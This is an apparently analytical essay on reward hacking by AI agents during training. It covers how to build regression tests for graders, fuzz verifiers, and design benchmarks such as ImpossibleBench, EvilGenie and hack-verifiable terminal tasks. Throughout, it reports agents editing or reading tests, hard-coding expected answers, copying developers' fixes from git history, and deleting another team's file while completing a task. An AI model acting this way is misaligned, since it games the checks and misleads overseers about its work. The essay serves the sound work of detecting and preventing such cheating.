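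How early a developer can find a fault also depends on which part failed. Developers can check a harness or a container for leaks before training a model on it by reading the code and searching the files, and BenchJack automates much of that work. A learned score has no rules to read, so developers have to test it with different answers and know what to vary. For example, nobody at OpenAI thought to vary the word "goblin" until it had spread through ChatGPT's responses.

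## From a found exploit to a lasting regression test

A patched grader can accept an old exploit again after a later change, and a model that has stopped using an exploit can start again after more training. These are separate faults and need separate tests. A test of the grader submits a known exploit and checks that it receives no reward. A test of the model gives it an opportunity to cheat and records whether it does.

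The two tests need opposite conditions. After developers close a leak, they can no longer tell from scores whether the policy would use it, although the logs may show the agent looking for it. For policy tests, they therefore leave some exploits open on purpose, in tasks that never supply training reward.

### What a grader's suite stores

The simplest regression test for a grader is a saved exploit with the verdict it should get. But the exploit can fail for reasons other than the fix, such as someone renaming a file it depends on or the grader rejecting everything. KernelBench's grader started rejecting everything when an imported repair overwrote a narrower one. Testing the grader on a saved honest solution as well would have exposed that fault.

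A SWE-Bench Pro task that Luo and colleagues repaired shows how a report becomes a stored test. The task asks for a function in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, that picks a usable language setting. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the history of the relevant file across all branches, found the commit with the developers' fix, and displayed that code before writing its own. The record of the run contains the exact command, so a program can rerun that command.

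The repair reduced the container's branches, tags and other pointers into the project's history from 692 to one. The saved command returns an error in the repaired container because the commit is gone. The table shows what a full entry for this exploit could contain. Luo and colleagues stored the command and checked the reference solution, but some of the other items are suggestions.

| Item | Entry for the Ansible exploit |
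|---|---|
| Exploit | The command that displays the fix from the Git history |
| Part that failed | Access to answers |
| Expected result | Git cannot find the commit |
| Variants | Other Git commands, copies elsewhere in the container, the project's page on the web |
| Work that must still pass | The reference solution and honest solutions from later attempts |
| Versions | The container, the tests and the software that runs them, before and after the repair |

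The old versions let a tester check that the test itself still works. The saved command should still succeed in the old container. If it fails in both containers, something else has broken the command, and its failure in the new one is not evidence that the repair works.

A test can also cover more than the recorded command. The repaired task includes a check that stops the container build if the fix is still in Git's database. No Git command can display a commit that isn't there, so this check covers every variant that uses the local history. It doesn't cover a copy of the fix outside Git, so the variants need their own tests.

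Honest solutions from new attempts belong in the suite too, because a later patch might accept only the reference.

A grader that always gives the same verdict on the same input needs one run on each stored case after every change. A language-model judge may change its verdict between runs, so it needs several runs per case.

### Fuzzing a verifier

Writing variants by hand is slow. Fuzzing, an established software testing method, automatically generates many unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers before training starts.

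The method takes tasks with known answers and alters those answers in set ways. In arithmetic, it adds a second, contradictory answer, removes the words "Final answer", or rewrites the number as an equivalent fraction. In tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something such as send an email, it changes the tool's name or repeats a field. In coding tasks, it writes programs that print the expected text instead of returning it. The alteration determines whether each case is labeled right or wrong.

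A loose checker and a strict one then judge every case. If only the loose checker accepts an answer, the case is a possible exploit, and the label shows which checker was right. Ray saves the answer, the label, both verdicts, and each checker's name and version. These records can serve as a regression suite, because running a new version of a checker on the saved answers shows which verdicts have changed.

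The loose arithmetic checker accepted an answer if the first number in it was right. For 7 + 5, it would pass "12 seems likely, but the final answer is 13". The loose arithmetic checker accepted 83% of wrong answers, the loose tool-call checker 87% and the loose code checker 56%. The strict checkers accepted none. Ray had put the bugs in deliberately and written the strict checkers to catch them, so these rates are weak evidence about verifiers in real use.

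Adding the repairs one at a time is more informative. Requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic checker's false positives from 100 of 120 wrong answers to 28. A check for contradictions removed none of those 28, and a stricter comparison of numbers removed them all. For tool calls, checking the values in the message helped most, halving the false positives from 374 to 187 of 500. The order affects these results because each check can only remove errors that earlier checks left.

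Ray also took the cases that only the loose checker accepted and altered them again. After one round, every case in the new set was a possible exploit. This is an easy way to get variants, but they all closely resemble the bugs the search started from.

### What a stricter checker gives up

Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source program for checking mathematical answers, on 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones. It accepted all the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Those 10 gave the correct number in a sentence, like "The total comes to 12", but lacked the marked final answer that Ray's rules require.

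Whether this is a fault depends on the task's instructions. If they require a marked final answer, the checker should reject that sentence. If they require only the sum, the sentence is correct and rejecting it is a false negative. Ray describes this as a mismatch between two sets of rules, which is fairer than calling it a bug in math-verify. A regression suite should therefore store the task's instructions along with the label, or a later maintainer may try to fix a checker that was working properly.

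A stricter checker based on the SymPy library accepted all 40 right answers and none of the 60 wrong ones. But it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. The 24 answers it couldn't parse all happened to be wrong, so rejecting them caused no errors in this test. It would also have rejected a right answer in one of those formats.

In an extreme case, jsonschema, a program that checks the structure of data, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls because it could not read any of them. A suite should count unreadable answers separately from answers that the grader read and rejected, since both would otherwise look like correct rejections.

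### ImpossibleBench: tasks that nobody can pass honestly

When testing policies, it is hard to tell a cheat from an honest pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest passes impossible. It takes coding tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. In one problem, a function must count the numbers with a certain property. The correct answer is two, but the altered test expects three. Any program that passes the altered tests must therefore have departed from the instructions.

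Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for each task in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, and the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it. For SWE-bench, they ran the altered tests on both the developers' fix and the unfixed code, and removed any version where either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench because it had no standard solutions.

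The agents could read and edit the tests, but the prompt told them not to change any test and to stop if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test or changed its answer based on how many times the test had called it.

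The rates depended heavily on the prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests, which is impossible, so a pass under that prompt is weaker evidence of a disposition to cheat. Letting agents flag a task for human attention and stop also cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, from 54% to 9%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. A developer who reruns such a test on a new model has to keep the prompt and the option to stop the same for the comparison to be informative.

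### EvilGenie: solvable tasks with three detectors

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) kept the tasks solvable and tried to detect cheating. An agent works on one of 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder that also contains the test cases and the script that runs them. It can cheat by storing the expected answers in its program or by editing the tests. To detect this, Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the test cases (up to ten per problem), recorded changes to the test files, and asked a language model to judge the final program. People then reviewed the cases that any of these methods flagged.

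Clear hacks were rare on the 145 problems with sound tests: OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI had one each, and Anthropic's Claude Code had three. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, also submitted partial solutions on 20.7% of these problems, such as a program that solves small inputs and returns 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these as undesirable but not as reward hacking. On the other nine problems, where the tests were wrong or rejected some valid answers, each agent stored expected answers two to four times.

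Each detector made mistakes. A few legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, and three of Claude's partial solutions passed every held-out test. Some programs with stored answers failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to passing programs would have missed them. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after solving the problem correctly, apparently to tidy up. The judges did best. Two of the seven models tried as judges made no errors on the sound problems, but the comparison included only 12 real cases.

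### Planted exploits whose use is recorded

A hack-verifiable environment contains an exploit that its designers planted and software that records when an agent uses it, so no judge has to interpret the run. For *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues built 21 text games that also give the agent access to a small file system. In single-player games, the files may reveal the solution or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, they contain the opponent's instructions, which the agent can read or alter.

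Of the 12 models, GPT-5.4 hacked least often, at least once in 8.5% of three-game series on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast hacked most often, in 28.5%. A model's use of one exploit poorly predicted its use of another. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but used a planted bug in 28% of series. In longer series of Wordle games, models that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

Three months later, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the method to 89 command-line tasks. A script copies each task's solution and tests into a folder called `admin`, and a monitor logs every time the agent opens or changes those files. The table shows, for each of four prompts, the share of runs in which the agent did so at least once.

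| Model | No warning | Told to avoid any exploit | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |

The second column is the most realistic, because a developer can forbid cheating in general but cannot name a leak that nobody has found. In four of the five models, the general warning roughly halved the rate of cheating, and naming the forbidden files nearly eliminated it. A test whose prompt names the exploit will therefore show much less cheating than ordinary use.

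Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because an agent may cheat in ways the monitor doesn't cover. That is true only if every logged access counts as cheating. The log records access reliably, but someone still has to decide whether each access was cheating, and some cases are doubtful. A notice in the folder explains what the files are for but does not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

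### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Gray Swan's announcement (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. The company also evaluates models privately for AI developers, but it funds the public tests itself.

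Its definition of reward hacking is broader than most and includes causing harm while completing the assigned task. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files and did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, but smaller gaps are harder to interpret with only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score about 4%, the same as a model that cheats about 4% of the time in every scenario. A developer could look for the specific weakness in the first model, but the second could cheat almost anywhere. A regression suite should therefore report results for each scenario as well as the average.

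### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a model makes 300 independent attempts and never cheats. Its true rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 attempts the bound is 0.99%. At that rate, a million attempts would contain almost 10,000 exploits.

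| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound | Exploits per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Luo and colleagues use a different formula, the Wilson interval, which gives slightly higher bounds. They found no proven hacks in the 96 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-6 Astra passed, which puts the upper bound on its rate of proven hacks at 3.85%. They also found none in the 295 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 passed on another benchmark, which puts its upper bound at 1.29%.

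An exploit rate of 1% would be a serious problem in training. With eight attempts per prompt, about one group in 13 would contain an exploit. The rate would probably rise, because GRPO reinforces a rewarded attempt most strongly when it is the only one in its group.

The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not. Suppose the 300 attempts are five runs of each of 60 scenarios, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario. The effective sample size is then 60, and the bound rises to 4.9%. With 25 scenarios it would be 11.3%, however often the tester repeated them. Adding new scenarios is therefore more useful than repeating existing ones. The bound still applies only to tasks like the ones tested, and it doesn't cover exploits that the model has no chance to use in the suite.

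### How a suite ages

A test suite can lose its value as models change, even if its code stays the same. Roth and colleagues ran four models from 2026 on the two older benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks, so neither benchmark now distinguishes well between them. GLM-5.2 cheated the least of the four on ImpossibleBench but the most on the command-line tasks, so a good result on one benchmark can't replace testing on the other.

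The cheating rate may also fall because models have become more capable. Roth and colleagues found in both of their studies that models cheat more on tasks they find hard, so a new model that can solve the whole suite honestly is less likely to cheat on it. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that the cheating may have moved to harder tasks. Maintainers need to add harder tasks as models improve and report the cheating rate alongside the honest success rate.

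Published tests can end up in training data. The 89 command-line environments and the agents' runs are public, so a future model could learn that a folder named `admin` is a trap without learning to leave a real leak alone. The script that plants the files works on any task in the same format, so maintainers can make new versions with little effort. They should also vary the folder's name and contents.

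A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this than in GPT-6 Astra. The model's 0.8% on Gray Swan's test may therefore understate how often it cheats in ordinary use, though no published result shows this. Checking samples of real work, as OpenAI did with the goblins, partly guards against the problem.

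When a judge decides what counts as cheating, changing the judge can change the measured rate of cheating. The UK AI Security Institute revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and still treats its rates as lower bounds, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Human judges can differ too. When two researchers in Luo and colleagues' study labelled the same runs, one was stricter in every case where they disagreed. A new judge should therefore regrade the old runs before anyone compares models tested before the change with models tested after it.

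The judge also needs its own regression suite, made up of runs with known labels. ImpossibleBench can supply the cheating runs, because every pass on its tasks is a known violation. In the original experiments, language models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks.

A policy suite is no longer a reliable test of a model that has been trained on it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues suggest training on planted exploits to reduce cheating. This may work, but the model will then do well on those exploits whether or not it has learned anything general. EleutherAI splits its exploit types into a training half and a test half, which avoids this problem if the halves differ in mechanism and not just in wording. Developers can likewise patch a grader against one set of exploits and hold back another for testing, but once they use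 a failure from the second set to design a repair, that set is no longer an independent test and they need new exploits to replace it.

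## How far hardening a grader can go

A grader can pass every case in its regression suite and still accept exploits that nobody has tried. Finding and patching exploits one at a time may never remove them all. In theory, almost any simplified reward has exploits. Some results leave no evidence for a grader to check, policies cheat more as honest work gets harder, and a patch can push a policy towards a new exploit.

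### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy reward can never make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) its average reward from the grader. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here π′ does the task better, but π gets the higher score. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy can never raise its score by doing the task worse.

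Two rewards are unhackable if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other unhackable pairs exist when policies may choose actions with any probabilities. A grader that gives policies different scores but doesn't rank them all correctly must therefore score some worse policy above a better one.

Suppose a task has only two possible answers, an honest one worth 1 and an exploit worth 0. If the policy answers honestly with probability p, its true reward is p. If the grader gives h points for the honest answer and e for the exploit, the policy's average score is e + p(h − e). When h is larger than e, the score rises with p, so the grader is equivalent to the true reward and ranks policies the same way. When h equals e, the grader is trivial because every policy gets the same score. When h is smaller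 than e, the policy can raise its score only by cheating more.

With three possible answers, a grader can simplify the goal by scoring two of them the same. Suppose a fast, correct program is worth 2, a slow, correct one 1 and a broken one 0. A grader with a strict time limit gives 1 point to the fast program and 0 to the others. A policy that always writes the slow program has a true reward of 1 and a score of 0. One that writes the fast program 30% of the time and a broken one otherwise has an average true reward of 0.6 and an average score of 0.3. Training on this grader would favour the second policy, although it is less useful.

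### Restricted policies and limited optimization

The time limit would be harmless if each policy always wrote the same kind of program, because the fast program ranks first on both measures and a tie between the other two doesn't reverse their order. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needs. This condition fails when there is one state and only two actions. The paper also extends the theory to simulators, showing that a policy can improve in an imperfect simulation while getting worse in reality, even if the reward is exactly right.

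In a summary of the original paper, also titled *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, one of its authors doubts that the exception for finite sets will help much in practice, because the safe proxy is little more than a slightly altered copy of the true reward. Also, language models sample their answers, so they behave like the mixed policy in the example. A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, doesn't avoid the problem either, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies near a given one.

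But the theorem shows only that a bad trade exists, not that training will find it or how much harm it would do. The definition also counts harmless cases. For example, a policy that solved climate change but washed no dishes would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though nobody expects training on dishwashing to produce such a policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose for some time before it fell, so a developer who stops optimizing early enough can benefit from a hackable proxy.

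*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more modest guarantee, but one closer to what a developer needs to know. It compares only two policies, one trained on a repaired reward and a reference policy, and shows that the repaired reward does not rank them in the wrong order.

How much a grader can safely omit depends on the combined value of what it omits. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because the missing kitchen is worth no more than either of them. It becomes unsafe if it also omits the bedroom, because the robot then scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. The medical rubrics failed in a similar way, because they gave little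 weight to false claims and padding, which together harmed the answers more than the extra completeness improved them.

### Results that leave no evidence

Even a perfect criterion is no use if the grader cannot observe whether the policy met it. Suppose an agent has to delete a file securely inside a container. Ordinary deletion removes the file's entry from its folder but leaves the data on the disk until it is overwritten. Secure deletion overwrites the data first. Both remove the file from the folder, so a test that checks only the folder gives the same result. A grader cannot distinguish outcomes that produce the same evidence, however many tests it runs on that evidence.

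More evidence could separate them, but it may be hard to get. For flash memory, which is used in phones and solid-state drives, *Security of IoT Device* (2022) describes reading every physical block as the most reliable check, but rules it out as too slow and costly for real use. Tests inside a container usually cannot read those blocks. A log of commands would show whether the agent ran an overwriting tool, but not whether an old copy survived elsewhere on the drive.

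Changing the task may be easier. A developer could ask for a deletion script and run it on a disk image, a file that stands in for a whole disk. The grader could then search the image's raw bytes for the deleted text.

Copied bug fixes pose the same problem, because a copied patch can be identical to one the agent worked out itself. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team therefore also checks the record of each run. A monitor searches the agent's commands, network requests and edits for known patterns, such as opening the original fix, and training penalises any match. Between training intervals, another model reviews a sample of runs and adds new patterns to the list.

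The team had already deleted later commits and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. Agents that searched the project's history then passed slightly less often than average (56.6% compared with 60.0%), so searching it no longer seemed to help. Agents that retrieved published solutions passed 72.3% of the time. These are correlations, and agents may search more on harder tasks, but they suggest why the team also wanted a monitor.

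On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed with a suspicious match averaged 28.57% after training without the monitor and 0.56% after training with it. The share that passed without a match rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor was used for both the training penalty and these counts, so a run that passed through copying it cannot recognise would be counted as a pass without a match. An independent audit of the passing runs would be better evidence.

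### Harder tasks bring more cheating

Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on the Reward Hacking Benchmark. Four hardening measures together cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. When each measure was used alone, the rate fell to 3.8% with strict grading outside the agent's sandbox, 4.1% with limited file access, 4.4% with checks on each step, and 5.2% with randomised intermediate outputs. If the measures worked independently, combining them would leave a rate of about 1.3%. The measured rate was lower, so they seem to complement each other.

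Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, more decoys and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, and the table shows six of these models.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
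| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is clear. The table shows that models that rarely hack on easy tasks may still hack on hard ones. It does not show hacking returning after a repair, because the standard rates come from the environments before hardening. Exploits also became more common in longer chains of tasks, rising sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check.

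The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3's post-training was mostly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated far more than DeepSeek-V3 in all four families of tasks. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, but the models' whole post-training differed, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

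### SpecBench: more capable models, smaller gaps

Whether more capable models hack more depends on what one counts. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programs to write, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature but not a second set that combined features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test needs all three in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, so a complete program should pass both sets. The measure is

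gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. The gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but never reached zero. It also grew with program size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. No gap was larger than 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines, but the largest was 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and longer searches for a better program did not reliably close the gap.

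Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap, but it also includes failures that aren't exploits. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the tests, which is plainly an exploit, but an agent whose features work separately and not together may just have designed the program badly.

In Thaman's results, the reasoning models generally cheated more than their developers' other models. SpecBench shows a different trend partly because it counts failures, whatever their cause, and more capable models fail less. Thaman counts exploits recorded in the logs, even when the final answer is right. Capability alone also doesn't reliably predict how often a model cheats. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of Thaman's tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%.

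### Must graders change as policies improve?

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can stay effective as a policy becomes more capable. The team says that for coding agents, writing a plausible solution has become easier than checking one. Users cannot list everything they want in advance, so a grader checks only part of it, and the policy learns in training to exploit whatever the grader misses.

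The team wants graders to be practical to run throughout training (scalability), to reflect what the user wants (faithfulness) and to remain reliable as the policy optimises against them (robustness). Most existing graders have at most two of these properties. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but check little of what users want. Language-model judges are scalable and cover more, but a policy can learn to exploit them. Human experts can be faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their graders during training.

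In its work on web pages, for example, policies trained with judges that read the code and looked at screenshots learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, runs them in a real browser and scores what happens. Policies trained with this judge scored higher on the test set, and their code did not keep getting longer.

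This is good evidence that some graders become less reliable as policies improve and that better graders help, but it does not prove that every grader will become less reliable. A proof checker needs no revision when a policy gets better at writing proofs, as long as the checker is sound and the theorem is stated correctly. The Qwen team's argument is most convincing for open-ended work, where nobody can write down the full criterion.

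### A hundred rounds of patches

Rebuilding a grader can also move the problem. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, had a model search for ways to score well in 72 simulated rule systems, on subjects such as finance, healthcare and immigration. They based 32 systems on real regulations, leaving out the amendments that had later closed loopholes. Another 20 had planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those to fictional worlds. Each round of training worked as follows:

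1. The policy reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all patches so far, then writes several plans.
2. A second model works out which actions each plan involves and simulates the results, which determine the reward. Plans that break a patch earn nothing.
3. Each successful loophole becomes a new written rule, which joins the patches for the next round.

The policy was not prompted to look for loopholes, but it found 61.25% of those that the real amendments had closed. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets was to book a flight to a farther city, take only hand luggage and get off at the stopover. The policy may have learned many of these tricks before this training, since sampling the same number of plans without it found 53.75%. On the invented systems, training did no better than the best of the other search methods.

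Liu and colleagues then extended the cycle to 100 rounds on five of the real systems. Scores peaked early on most systems, but the policy kept finding loopholes until the end. Many later plans relied on the same mechanism as earlier ones but followed the wording of the patches more closely. The patches often banned what a plan visibly did without changing the reason it scored well. Increasing the penalties in the scoring criteria delayed the first discovery but hardly reduced the number of loopholes found.

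One language model simulated the outcomes, and another judged whether a plan matched a known loophole. The second model's judgments agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 examples. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real harm.

Written rules are also easier to get around than many repairs to a coding environment. A plan can follow a rule's wording and still defeat its purpose, but a model can't recover a deleted commit by rewording its answer. Poolside's model turned to the web after the later commits were removed, but it could no longer copy from the repository's history. Displacement is therefore a stronger argument against patches that describe an exploit than against patches that remove what the exploit depends on.

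Regulators could also run the search on a rule before it takes effect, though experts would still need to check the results. In a system based on US drug patents, the first patches matched reforms from 2003 and 2013, in that order, and later ones resembled bills that Congress had not passed.

### Better graders or a better disposition?

Some researchers prioritize improving graders, because a policy cannot learn an exploit that never earns reward. Jose and Stastny's patched environment prevented both hacking and the wider misconduct that came with it. Zeng and colleagues found that hardening can also hold against stronger models. It protects far less well against attackers that can read the verifier.

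The opposing view is that graders will always have exploitable flaws, so training has to change the policy's disposition, or what it tends to do when it could cheat. In Thaman's comparison, all 13 models faced the same flaws, but their exploit rates ranged from zero to 13.9%, which is good evidence that disposition matters. Once people use a model for real work, there may be no grader at all. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from a flawed grader, but replications have had conflicting results on how well it works.

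Relying on disposition is difficult because developers must also use a grader to train and measure it. A model may look honest because the test was too easy, as Thaman's harder tasks suggest. A good disposition also doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. A policy that never deliberately cheats can still learn to write long, inaccurate answers if the rubric rewards them.

If 20% of tasks are hackable and a model exploits 10% of those, it cheats on 2% of all tasks, and halving either figure halves that rate. During training, though, each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely, so the exploit rate depends partly on how many tasks are hackable. This is a good reason to repair graders before training starts, especially when the fault is in the harness or in access to answers, because those repairs are often simple to make and easy to test.

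The agent's disposition matters more when there is no practical way to fix the grader. If the grader can check only that a file is gone from its folder, the user has to rely on the agent to overwrite the data.
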